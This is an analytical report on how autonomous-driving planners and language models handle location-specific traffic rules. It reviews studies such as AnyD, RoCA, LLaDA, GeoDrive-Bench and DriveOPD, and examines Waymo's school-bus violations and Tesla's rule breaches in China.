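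That flaw also affected the same study's attempt to condition the planner on location. A small network received the location's coordinates and used them to adjust 36,608 of the planner's numbers. Its best run cut the average offset from 13.7 to 5.7 meters, but the planned paths covered only 12 meters in eight seconds, about walking pace, while the default's covered 167 meters. Li and colleagues withdrew the method.

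Proximity doesn't explain why the Nagoya expert did well either. In a suburb next to one of the other training locations, the nearest expert was 1.4 meters worse than Nagoya's. Distance would be an even poorer guide to traffic law, because the nearest expert to Dover might come from Calais, where people drive on the other side of the road. A company should choose the expert by jurisdiction to get the right rule, which takes only a map of borders. The three test maps can't show how well that would work, because they are in Aichi, as Nagoya is, and the same national law applies.

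### Twenty local scenes

Since choosing among experts helped so little, Li and colleagues trained the planner further on 20 scenes from the suburban district, mixed with 200 from the four original locations. This took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. Like NOMAD, the method needs no recordings of local drivers, because it calculates the reward from the map and the planned route. The average offset on the three new maps was 6.9 meters, compared with 12.4 meters for the default on the same kind of test scenes.

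The old scenes are included to prevent forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. One version trained without them reached an even lower offset on the new maps, 4.0 meters, but its offsets at the four original locations rose by 37.8 meters in total, more than 9 meters each. Training with the old scenes kept the total rise to 0.9 meters.

Mixing in old scenes is less useful if the old and new places have conflicting rules. An imitation-trained planner with no cue to where it is would learn a blend of the two rules, so the old scenes would help it retain the old rule but also lead it to apply that rule in the new place. A planner that has to drive in both places needs a location input as well as the old scenes.

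AnyD offers some support for combining a city label with further training. Zhu and colleagues added recordings from Guangzhou, China, to those from the original 11 cities and continued training. AnyD's average error in the original cities barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.04 meters, while the error of the earlier planner, which has no city label, rose from 1.24 to 1.33 meters. The two planners also differ in design, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

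The reward in the Japanese study includes terms for progress, following the route, comfort and avoiding collisions, but none for traffic lights or right of way. The new scenes also contain no other vehicles for the planner to yield to. After the training, its plans covered 187 meters in eight seconds, up from 164. That is an average of 84 km/h on campus, suburban and park roads, more than twice the top speed of the group's own test vehicle. The lower offset therefore did not come from knowledge of the local traffic code.

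Li and colleagues also trained a planner on three nuPlan cities at a time and tested it in the fourth, using no extra scenes from the test city. In Singapore, the offset fell from 8.6 to 5.6 meters. In a single run, they found a gap between this planner and those given extra training on Singapore, and described the transfer as partial. Over three runs, the gap nearly disappeared, with the Singapore-trained planners averaging between 5.1 and 5.6 meters. Either those planners learned little about local driving from the Singapore scenes, or the offset didn't measure what they learned.

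But in closed-loop simulation, the extra training lowered the planner's overall score in Singapore from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the road from 0.97 to 0.76. Scores also fell in the three American cities, so driving on the left can't be the main reason for the drop.

### Between Boston and Singapore with local recordings

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested local training with a more informative measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. RoCA is an addition to an existing end-to-end planner. It stores groups of example driving situations, each paired with a path, and predicts a path for a new scene from the examples most like it:

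p = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ (W − w̄)

The vector e summarizes the new scene, B contains the 64 stored examples in the best-matching group, and W contains their paths, whose average is w̄. The function κ measures similarity. The prediction is the group's average path plus a correction based mainly on the examples that resemble the new scene. The same calculation, known as a Gaussian process, also estimates uncertainty, which is high when no stored example is similar to the new scene.

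RoCA first uses these predictions to stabilize the planner's original training. In the new city, the predictions can also stand in for human paths where none have been recorded. Yasarla and colleagues tried both uses with SparseDrive, which Fang and colleagues also moved from Boston to Singapore.

| Training of SparseDrive | Path error, Boston to Singapore | Collision rate | Path error, Singapore to Boston | Collision rate |
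|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city only | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 1.014 m | 0.241% |
| First city only, with RoCA | 0.791 m | 0.154% | 0.886 m | 0.156% |
| RoCA, then images from the new city | 0.711 m | 0.132% | 0.688 m | 0.115% |
| Ordinary training on human paths in the new city | 0.544 m | 0.114% | 0.671 m | 0.122% |
| RoCA with human paths in the new city | 0.492 m | 0.096% | 0.511 m | 0.104% |

In the transfer to Singapore, ordinary training on local recordings reduced the planner's error by 0.36 meters, and the full RoCA method reduced it by 0.41. With another planner, VAD, ordinary training reduced the error by only 0.05 meters, from 1.245 to 1.193, while RoCA reduced it to 0.946 with the same recordings. RoCA's advantage over ordinary training therefore depends heavily on the planner it starts from.

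The third row helps separate the effect of local driving from other causes of the gain. At that stage the planner received images of Singapore, but its substitute answers came from a module trained in Boston. Its path error fell by 0.08 meters even though it had no record of what Singapore drivers did. That part of the gain almost certainly comes from steadier handling of unfamiliar images.

A planner can learn local rules from human paths recorded in Singapore, because drivers there follow those rules. SparseDrive nearly halved its average error, but a planner can do that without learning who goes first at a junction, since drivers have to negotiate right of way in only a percent or two of typical recordings. RoCA's tests are open-loop, and they measure performance in the new city without checking whether it dropped in the old one.

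RoCA reduces the data needed for local training. With 5% of the Singapore training data, chosen for high uncertainty, it reached a path error of 0.673 meters, compared with 0.823 meters for ordinary training on a random 15%. Choosing uncertain scenes could also help with rare rules, but only if the planner is uncertain about them. A planner trained on thousands of examples of drivers turning on red in Boston may be completely confident about doing the same in a city that bans it, and this method would then skip the scenes needed to learn the ban.

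Differences between tests are as large as some of these gains. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the Boston-trained SparseDrive had a path error above a meter in every Singapore district, compared with 0.904 meters here.

### A description of local traffic in the map

In *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace the city label with a description calculated from local traffic. One network compresses short stretches of recorded driving into a few numbers, and a second is trained to reconstruct the driving from them. The map stores a histogram of those numbers for each location. As the car drives, it retrieves the histograms for the roads around it and combines them with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. One shared planner then decides whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on.

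Adding a new place requires only a new map entry, so the planner can't forget the old places. During training, the researchers hide the histograms half the time so that the planner can also drive without them.

Deng and colleagues compared recordings from several roads to check whether the numbers differ from one place to another. Their measure divides the difference between two roads by the variation within each. It was 41.8 between German highways and the US-101 highway in Los Angeles, but 141.4 between US-101 and Lankershim Boulevard, a city street. Both Los Angeles roads are under the same traffic law, so the numbers seem to reflect the type of road and its speeds far more than the jurisdiction. This is to be expected, because the inputs in this comparison were a car's speed and acceleration, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between the two cars.

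The driving test used four locations in one simulated town in CARLA: a highway, a roundabout, a left turn across traffic and a merge. The other cars drove in a fixed style specific to each location, which included how readily they changed lanes. A small planner trained on all four locations without the histograms avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes. A larger planner with a separate expert for each location, a design inspired by AnyD, avoided them in 89.7%. The planner with histograms was safer than both, but the one with experts got further along its routes.

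The locations differ in layout and driving style but not in law, so this is evidence that a planner can use stored information about local habits. The descriptions could convey priority to the right only if they included encounters between crossing cars and showed which car went first.

### Rule, road shape or speed?

AnyD's results by type of situation give the best indication of what a location input teaches.

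| Situation | Path error without the city label | Path error with AnyD |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 7.66 m | 1.37 m |
| Right turns | 1.43 m | 1.19 m |
| Intersections without signs or signals | 0.77 m | 0.72 m |
| Red lights | 0.66 m | 0.60 m |
| Stop signs | 0.63 m | 0.66 m |

By far the largest gain is on highways, where right of way rarely matters. The errors there also fit a constant error in speed. The planner predicts positions at half-second intervals up to 2.5 seconds, so the average position is 1.5 seconds ahead. If its speed were wrong by 5.1 meters per second throughout, the average error would be 5.1 × 1.5 = 7.7 meters and the final error 5.1 × 2.5 = 12.8 meters. Zhu and colleagues report 7.66 and 12.80. A constant error in direction would give the same ratio, but on a highway an error in speed is much more likely, so AnyD seems mainly to have learned how fast cars go.

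At intersections and red lights, where local rules matter most, the error fell by 5 and 6 centimeters, and at stop signs it rose slightly. A few drivers going instead of waiting could account for differences of that size in either direction, so these averages can't show whether AnyD learned a rule.

In a separate set of runs, the planner also improved when Zhu and colleagues divided each city into districts by traffic patterns and used the district as the label. With three districts, the error in Miami fell from 1.60 to 1.11 meters. Downtown Miami and the beach have different streets and speeds but the same rules about who goes first.

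The most direct evidence that a model has learned a local rule comes from changing only the location label. When Zhu and colleagues gave AnyD the same picture with Boston's label and then with Singapore's, the part of the image that most affected the network moved from the middle and right to the left. This fits Singapore's left-hand traffic, and the scenery can't explain it. But the shift only shows which parts of the image mattered to the network, and the planned path might not have moved to the other lane.

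The same label swap could test how a planner behaves at a red light. An experimenter could show it one clear junction, labeled first as Yonkers and then as New York City, and compare how often it plans to turn. AnyD can't be tested this way because neither place is among its 11 cities.

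## Can a language model apply the local traffic code?

Almost every jurisdiction has published a written traffic code, which, unlike AnyD's city label, doesn't depend on local recordings. A large language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text, can process the code as published, so engineers don't have to turn each rule into an input or a reward.

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that uses a language model to adapt a driving plan to the local driver handbook.

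### Looking up a rule and rewriting the plan

LLaDA works entirely on text. Its inputs are a plan ("turn right"), a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking, and the handbook for the current location. It produces a new plan in three steps:

1. The language model GPT-4 condenses the plan and the situation into one or two short phrases.
2. A plain text search picks out every handbook paragraph that contains one of the phrases.
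3. GPT-4 receives those paragraphs along with the original plan and writes an instruction of fewer than 20 words.

LLaDA gave correct instructions for turning right on red in two cities. For a San Francisco driver in New York City, the instruction was not to turn unless a sign permits it. For a New York City driver in San Francisco, it was to stop, yield to pedestrians and turn if no sign forbids it. But someone has to specify the location by supplying the right handbook and naming the place in the prompt.

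The search can also miss a rule if the words don't match. A car approaching an unmarked German crossing might have the plan "go straight" and detect nothing unexpected. The paragraph on priority to the right may not contain those words, so GPT-4 might never receive it.

Even with the right handbook, a language model can apply the rule from the driver's home country. In one example, an emergency vehicle comes up behind a Californian driver on a German highway, and LLaDA's instruction is to move to the right. Li, Wang and colleagues themselves note that having everyone pull over to the right is the American rule and isn't standard in Germany. In slow traffic there, cars in the left lane move left to open a corridor, so a driver in that lane who followed the instruction would block it.

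The team showed 24 people the relevant law and asked them to judge eight such instructions. In 70.3% of their answers, the participants said the instruction strictly followed the law, and in 82.8% they said it was very or extremely useful. Some people therefore found an instruction useful even though they didn't say it strictly followed the law.

The team connected LLaDA to GPT-Driver, a planner that uses a language model to write a path as a list of coordinates. They trained GPT-Driver on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it in Boston. GPT-Driver first planned a path. LLaDA then looked up the Boston handbook and produced guidance, such as driving on the right and using the left lane to overtake or turn left. GPT-Driver planned again with that guidance.

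With LLaDA, the average path error over three seconds fell from 0.63 to 0.62 meters, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. A one-centimeter improvement is very little evidence that the planner applied a local rule. Wrong-side driving must also have been rare before LLaDA was added, which left little for the handbook to correct. If GPT-Driver had put the car one lane over, about 3 meters off, in a fifth of the scenes, those scenes alone would have added 0.6 meters to the average error. The test is open-loop, and it has no control in which GPT-Driver plans again with the Singapore handbook or with irrelevant text, so planning a second time may have contributed more to the improvement than the traffic rules did.

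### A benchmark that hides the country

Ma and colleagues released GeoDrive-Bench in June 2026 to test whether vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can work out the location of a driving scene for themselves. The benchmark has 5,053 four-option questions about scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States. The questions never name the country.

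The team wrote a 20-section handbook for each country and listed 13 kinds of situation in which national rules or customs differ, such as roundabouts, bus lanes and U-turns. An object detector searched public driving datasets for frames with the relevant objects. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, then selected the scenes that fit, described each one and wrote the questions. Its wrong answer options would be right in another country, so common sense alone shouldn't be enough to answer.

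A further check replaced each question's traffic rule with the corresponding rule from each of the other five countries, leaving the scene and the question unchanged. A question was kept only if at least one replacement changed the correct answer. This check and some basic filtering reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,873, and a later review reduced them to 5,053.

The swap removes questions with the same answer everywhere, but it is a weak filter because one different answer among the five other countries is enough to keep a question. If five of the six countries share a rule, a model that always applies that rule will be right in all five.

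The questions cover four tasks: perception (what the scene contains), prediction (what other road users will do), planning (what the car should do), and region. Region questions are about national rules or conventions that the picture might not show, such as the shape of a school warning sign.

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They left out proprietary models because outsiders can't retrain them, so the results cover small models, not the strongest ones available. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the best models tested, without and with the relevant handbook clause in the prompt.

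| Model and task | China | US | UK | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, perception | 75 → 74 | 93 → 95 | 84 → 85 | 18 → 96 | 80 → 83 | 87 → 86 |
| InternVL3-8B, prediction | 67 → 71 | 74 → 81 | 64 → 58 | 63 → 87 | 70 → 80 | 80 → 75 |
| InternVL3-8B, planning | 65 → 84 | 83 → 88 | 74 → 76 | 85 → 82 | 80 → 82 | 79 → 72 |
| InternVL3-8B, region | 49 → 64 | 39 → 63 | 34 → 62 | 27 → 51 | 33 → 59 | 43 → 69 |
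| Qwen3-VL-8B, perception | 66 → 56 | 96 → 96 | 85 → 81 | 16 → 95 | 72 → 76 | 86 → 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prediction | 71 → 76 | 63 → 81 | 70 → 70 | 49 → 84 | 72 → 78 | 78 → 81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, planning | 74 → 83 | 73 → 87 | 63 → 77 | 84 → 88 | 66 → 86 | 57 → 80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, region | 44 → 67 | 56 → 70 | 31 → 66 | 30 → 53 | 31 → 52 | 47 → 69 |

Over all questions, InternVL3-8B rose from 61.0% to 77.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 58.8% to 77.7%. Guessing would give 25%.

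Japanese perception questions contribute the most to these gains. Many of Japan's questions are about road signs, and its stop sign is an upside-down red triangle instead of the octagon used in most countries. The models often noticed the sign but didn't connect it with the rule. The published percentages are consistent with about 495 Japanese perception questions, a tenth of the benchmark. These questions account for nearly half of InternVL3-8B's gain (7.7 of 16.2 points). On planning, the task closest to choosing a maneuver, the model's accuracy rose only from 76% to 81%.

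A model can also answer some questions from the clause alone. Given a clause that bans turns on red in Japan, for example, it can choose "wait" without seeing the junction. InternVL3-8B scored 65.5% with the clause and no picture, compared with 61.0% with the picture and no clause.

### The wrong clause, or too many clauses

In practice, a system may retrieve the wrong passage, or a whole handbook in which the right passage is hard to find. Ma and colleagues tested both cases. The last two columns of the table average the results for the four tasks, weighted by the number of questions.

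| Model | No rule, answer only | No rule, step-by-step reasoning | Relevant clause | Irrelevant clause | Whole handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | 77.2% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 50.5% | 77.7% | 57.8% | 61.5% |

The models scored much lower with an irrelevant clause than with the relevant one, and Ma and colleagues conclude that they rely on whatever rule they receive without checking it against the scene. But the models mostly lost the benefit of the relevant clause. The prompts that include a clause also ask for step-by-step reasoning, and this instruction alone lowered the scores of five of the seven models. Compared with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning but gives no rule, the irrelevant clause barely lowered the scores of InternVL3-8B and Gemma3-12B, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored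 higher with it.

The irrelevant clause came from another section of the same country's handbook, so a question about turning might come with a rule about parking. None of these tests covers a car near a border that retrieves the neighboring city's rule on turning on red. That mistake is harder to detect, because the rule fits the scene and nothing in the picture contradicts it.

Replacing the single clause with the whole handbook hurt planning in only one of the three models. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 83% to 51%, while InternVL3-8B and Gemma3-12B did about as well with either. According to the paper's main text, the handbook covers several countries, but according to its appendix, it covers only the country in the picture. If the appendix is right, the models did not have to choose the right country's rules themselves.

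### Training the handbook into the model

A handbook can run to thousands of words, which slows the model down if every prompt has to include it. Ma and colleagues therefore developed DriveOPD, a method that tries to train the rules into the model itself. It makes two copies of one model, a teacher that receives the handbook and a student that doesn't. For each question, the training goes through four steps:

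1. The student receives the pictures and the question, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same pictures and question plus the country's handbook, with the words "this country" in place of the name.
3. The teacher goes through the student's text and calculates, at every point, how likely each possible next word is.
4. The training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher never changes.

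The training minimizes

L = (1/n) Σₜ D_KL(π_T(·|x, q, H, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_S(·|x, q, y₍<t₎))

In this formula, x stands for the pictures, q for the question and H for the handbook. The student's text y has n words or word pieces, and y₍<t₎ is the part before position t. The teacher's and student's probabilities are π_T and π_S, and D_KL is the same divergence used to keep NOMAD close to its Boston planner.

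Because the student writes the text, it gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which ordinary imitation learning doesn't provide.

DriveOPD raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.9% to 75.7% and InternVL3-8B from 61.0% to 77.3% without any rule in the prompt. The differences between countries also shrank. For InternVL3-8B, the standard deviation across the six countries fell from 10.9 points to 4.9. The retrained InternVL3-8B still scored about 75% when the prompt included an irrelevant clause.

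These gains are hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues tested the student on the same 5,053 questions they trained it on. They argue that the answers didn't leak, since the training never uses the correct option. But the teacher has the handbook the questions are based on, and the original InternVL3-8B answers 77% of the questions correctly when given the relevant clause. The student's final score of 77.3% could therefore come from memorizing the teacher's answers to individual questions or from learning the rules. Only a test on new questions could distinguish the two.

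DriveOPD also trains on all six countries. Leaving one out would test whether the student can apply what it learned to a country whose handbook the teacher never had. There is little reason to expect that it could, except where that country shares rules with one of the training countries.

### Camera, country and answer key

Each country's scenes come from a single dataset, such as nuScenes for Singapore and Waymo for the United States. Each dataset has its own cameras, colors and image shape, so a model could learn to recognize the dataset instead of the country. DriveOPD's student had more opportunity to learn this than the untrained models because it trained on all six datasets. Blurring the images enough to degrade sign text and lane markings lowered the better untrained models' scores by only 2 to 3 points when they answered directly, so the fine details that distinguish countries seem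 to matter little to the score.

nuScenes offers a simple check, because the same type of car recorded its scenes in Boston and Singapore. An experimenter could put GeoDrive-Bench's questions to the retrained model with Boston pictures from nuScenes. If the model answered with Singapore's rules, it would be recognizing the camera.

The answer key also has problems. Ma and colleagues call the questions human-validated, but experts reviewed only a random 10% sample. The team then adjusted the instructions for another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, until it agreed with the experts on 91% of that sample, and used it to judge the full set. Human reviewers checked the borderline cases. Agreement could be lower on questions not used in the adjustment, and experts might reject a few hundred of the 5,053 labels.

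The source material is sometimes inconsistent. In the list of situations, India bans the near-side turn on red by default, but in the handbook for India, the turn is generally legal unless a sign or signal prohibits it. A model could give the lawful answer to such a question and still be marked wrong.

Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than driving, because the list already contains the right maneuver and the cautious option is often correct. Ma and colleagues found that models without a picture could do fairly well on prediction and planning by choosing to slow down or yield. Other questions, such as which colors a country uses for its license plates, have no bearing on a maneuver.

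### Driving tests as a source of questions

Official driving tests avoid some of these problems, because a licensing authority has already settled the answers. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) collected test questions and handbooks from 15 countries in nine languages and tested 15 vision-language models. GPT-4o answered 53% of the multiple-choice test questions correctly. The 13 open models scored between 10% and 18%, partly because many of them didn't answer in the required format. GPT-4o did better on multiple-choice questions about road signs in simulated scenes, answering 87% correctly.

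Those models are now old. A year later, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, built 26,000 text questions from the handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. GPT-4o scored 92.0%, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 53% because GPT-4o had helped write the questions and could retrieve handbook passages. On a harder set of 1,249 questions, it scored 78.9%.

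Wei and colleagues also measured how much the retrieved passages helped smaller models that reasoned step by step.

| Model | All questions, no handbook | All questions, with passages | Intersections, no handbook | Intersections, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 72.2% | 76.9% | 62.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 48.9% | 64.2% | 49.6% | 61.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.1% | 77.3% | 79.7% | 85.0% |

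Retrieval helped all three, and for Gemma-2 the gain at intersections was three times the average. But the passages came from a collection that covered all 51 jurisdictions, and Wei and colleagues don't break the results down by state. A passage from Ohio's handbook would often answer a question about Texas correctly, so these figures show that having a handbook helps, but not how much it helps to have the local one.

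In the same study, GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of the text questions about intersections, but only 51% to 60% of the right-of-way questions that included a picture of vehicles at a junction. It could apparently recall the rule but couldn't work out from the image which car the rule favored.

Real traffic often involves several rules at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 70,000 questions from the traffic codes of five countries for *DriveCombo* and tested 14 models, including GPT-5 Pro. Accuracy fell as the questions combined more rules, and fell most when one rule required an action that another prohibited. Human drivers answered over 98% correctly. The team tested each country's rules separately, though, so a model never had to decide which country's rule applied.

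*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) simulates the Italian driver's license exam, which has 30 questions and allows three errors. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would pass only about 65% of such exams if its errors were independent.

Knowledge of one country's code doesn't reliably carry over to another's. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes models trained on questions about the German code. The models' results on Austrian and Irish driving rules varied, even though traffic keeps right in both Germany and Austria.

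Training on driving-test material seems to improve planning. Lu and colleagues found that a model trained on nuScenes alone had an average path error of 1.13 meters, compared with 0.77 meters for one also trained on their driving-test material. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report a 17.3% reduction from training on their questions. Traffic rules probably don't explain much of this improvement. As Wei and colleagues point out, nuScenes is mostly uneventful and has few signs, so a planner has little chance to use the rules there. Extra training on road images could have the same effect.

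### Retrieving the law for a planner

Several newer systems follow LLaDA in looking up the law while the car drives. They differ mainly in what happens to the retrieved rule.

One option is to give the local traffic rules to a language model that advises the planner. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes such a system, which also separates binding law from guidance. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes a similar one in which the language model checks each proposed maneuver against regional traffic documents.

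A planner can ignore advice. The survey on legal and logical specifications also describes a stricter design, in which the planner chooses from a fixed list of maneuvers and the system deletes the illegal ones. If the car detects a no-passing zone, the system removes overtaking from the list. This is much more dependable than written advice, but it works only for rules that forbid a maneuver outright. Priority to the right requires waiting for one particular car, so the system would have to delete driving straight on and restore it once that car has passed.

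*MILD* (2026) presents a system that stores traffic rules as short, versioned texts that engineers can update when the law changes. The search query includes the jurisdiction, so the system doesn't have to infer it from the scenery. Automatic checks then compare the driving plan with the retrieved rules, which can catch a plan that breaks those rules but not a retrieval error. If the search returned Yonkers's rule for a car in the Bronx, an illegal turn would pass the checks.

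Citations make it easier to discover afterwards that a model applied the wrong city's rule. *DriveMCP* (2026) describes a driver-assistance system that gives its advice together with the source passage from a set of rules for the jurisdiction. An engineer who reviews the trip can then see which city's rule the system applied.

### One red light, from picture to maneuver

In the earlier Bronx example, a car turning right at a plain red light has to wait for green. A system built from the parts above has to get from the camera image to that decision, and each step can fail separately.

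A language model first has to describe the scene. Traffic signals are a common source of error at this step, even for large models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected questions from GeoDrive-Bench, 42% of the faults were misjudged traffic lights. If the model describes a red light as green, nothing prompts the system to look up a rule about red lights.

The system also needs its location. InternVL3-8B can often recognize the country from a picture. In one example, it identified Japan from the writing, India from its auto-rickshaws and China from its license plates. But in the Bronx the system also needs the city, which it can usually get from a satellite position but not from the picture.

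The rule has to match the place just as closely. According to GeoDrive-Bench's American handbook, the rule on turning on red varies by state and locality, but the handbook doesn't list the exceptions, so the system needs New York City's own rule to drive there.

A model that knows the place may still use the wrong rule. InternVL3-8B recognized the countries in that example, but when it had to choose the school warning sign, it chose a yellow diamond every time, which was wrong in the United Kingdom, India and China. A model could recognize New York City and still apply the usual American rule to the turn.

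Finally, the system has to turn "wait for green" into a path that keeps the car behind the line. In LLaDA's experiment, GPT-Driver received LLaDA's guidance as text, and nothing forced the new path to follow it. Deleting the right turn from a list of possible maneuvers would be safer. Li, Wang and colleagues also considered LLaDA too slow for closed-loop driving. A car already standing at a red light can wait a few seconds for an answer, but that delay is too long for a car approaching an unmarked crossing at 10 meters per second.

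If each of these five steps were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right 77% of the time. For the chain to reach 99%, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

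## Which local rules have deployed driving systems broken?

The best-documented cases of a deployed system breaking a local rule involve Waymo's robotaxis and American school buses. Federal agencies have published files on these violations, and Waymo has explained the cause of some of them. The evidence on Tesla's driver-assistance system in China and Europe comes mostly from company statements and news reports, which don't establish the causes.

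### Waymo and American school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. All 50 states require other drivers to stop and stay stopped, according to the website Self Driving Cars 360. Germany's traffic code lets drivers pass a school bus that has stopped with its hazard lights on, provided they keep to walking pace and don't endanger the passengers.

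On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

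Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room.

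So the software had the rule about school buses, and the car had detected the bus. But a bad prediction triggered a second rule, about making way, and the software gave that rule priority. An engineer who checked only whether the software contained the Texas or Georgia law would have found nothing wrong. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned.

In the first event that Waymo traced to this fault, a car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. A car that applied the German rule might have done much the same. A bystander couldn't have told whether the software lacked the American rule or had overridden it, and the public knows only because of Waymo's filing.

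Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, so that staying stopped for a school bus takes precedence over making way. It filed the update as a recall on December 10. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

### After the fix

More violations followed, at least one of them for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes that case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

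In this case the car stopped correctly, but a person misjudged the scene. According to the same account, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The companies and agencies involved have counted different things over different periods. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) and Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) report the Austin school district's counts, and Education Week (2026) reports Atlanta's.

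| Who counted | What and when | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the fault, September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations from the start of the school year to November 20, 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | The same, to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations from May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |

The software release that Waymo blamed dates from late August, but Atlanta's count of nine violations goes back to May. The release can't have caused any violations that happened before it. Reuters later reported six in Atlanta, so the count is also uncertain.

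Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer complained that five of Austin's first 19 violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter offering reassurance about its updates. Some cars didn't receive the update until November 17, so those five violations may not show that the fix failed. But the delay can't explain the violations in January.

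In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A parking lot has no oncoming traffic or other drivers passing the bus, so the test may not have reproduced whatever caused the violations on the street.

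In November the district had also asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This cruder remedy would have kept most of the cars away from the buses, whatever the cause of the problem. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and the district repeated its request in January.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, points out that the total number of incidents is confidential. Apart from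 the remote assistant's mistake, the cause of the later incidents is unknown. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the period after it was much longer than the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the update.

Waymo told reporters that it has improved its cars' behavior and has received no citations since March. The NTSB is investigating another passing in Austin on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The lack of citations is encouraging but doesn't rule out violations, because the 5 mph event in September led to no citation and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

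### Why the counts don't give a rate

Austin's school district counted about 1.5 violations a week in the fall of 2025, when Waymo's whole fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week. The resulting rate of one Austin violation per 1.3 million miles means very little, because most of those miles were probably in other cities, and many were at night or on weekends, when no school bus was running.

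A useful failure rate would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove past. In Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.15% if Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week, and 3% if they met 50. The cameras on Austin's buses photograph vehicles that fail to stop, so they don't record the encounters that went well. A comparison with human drivers also requires the number of encounters. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of improper passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

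### Tesla and bus lanes in China

Before Tesla released its driver-assistance software in China, its chief executive, Elon Musk, named bus lanes as an obstacle. He told investors that the lanes are open to other cars only at certain hours and that a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic ticket (quoted in Ionescu, 2025, *Tesla Robotaxis Encounter New Challenges in China*).

Tesla released a limited version on February 25, 2025. Drivers soon reported fines for using bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight from turning lanes, according to Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media*. The most prominent report is a car blogger's own video, which isn't enough to estimate the number of violations. Musk's statement is stronger evidence, but it describes a difficulty in development rather than a car's behavior on the road.

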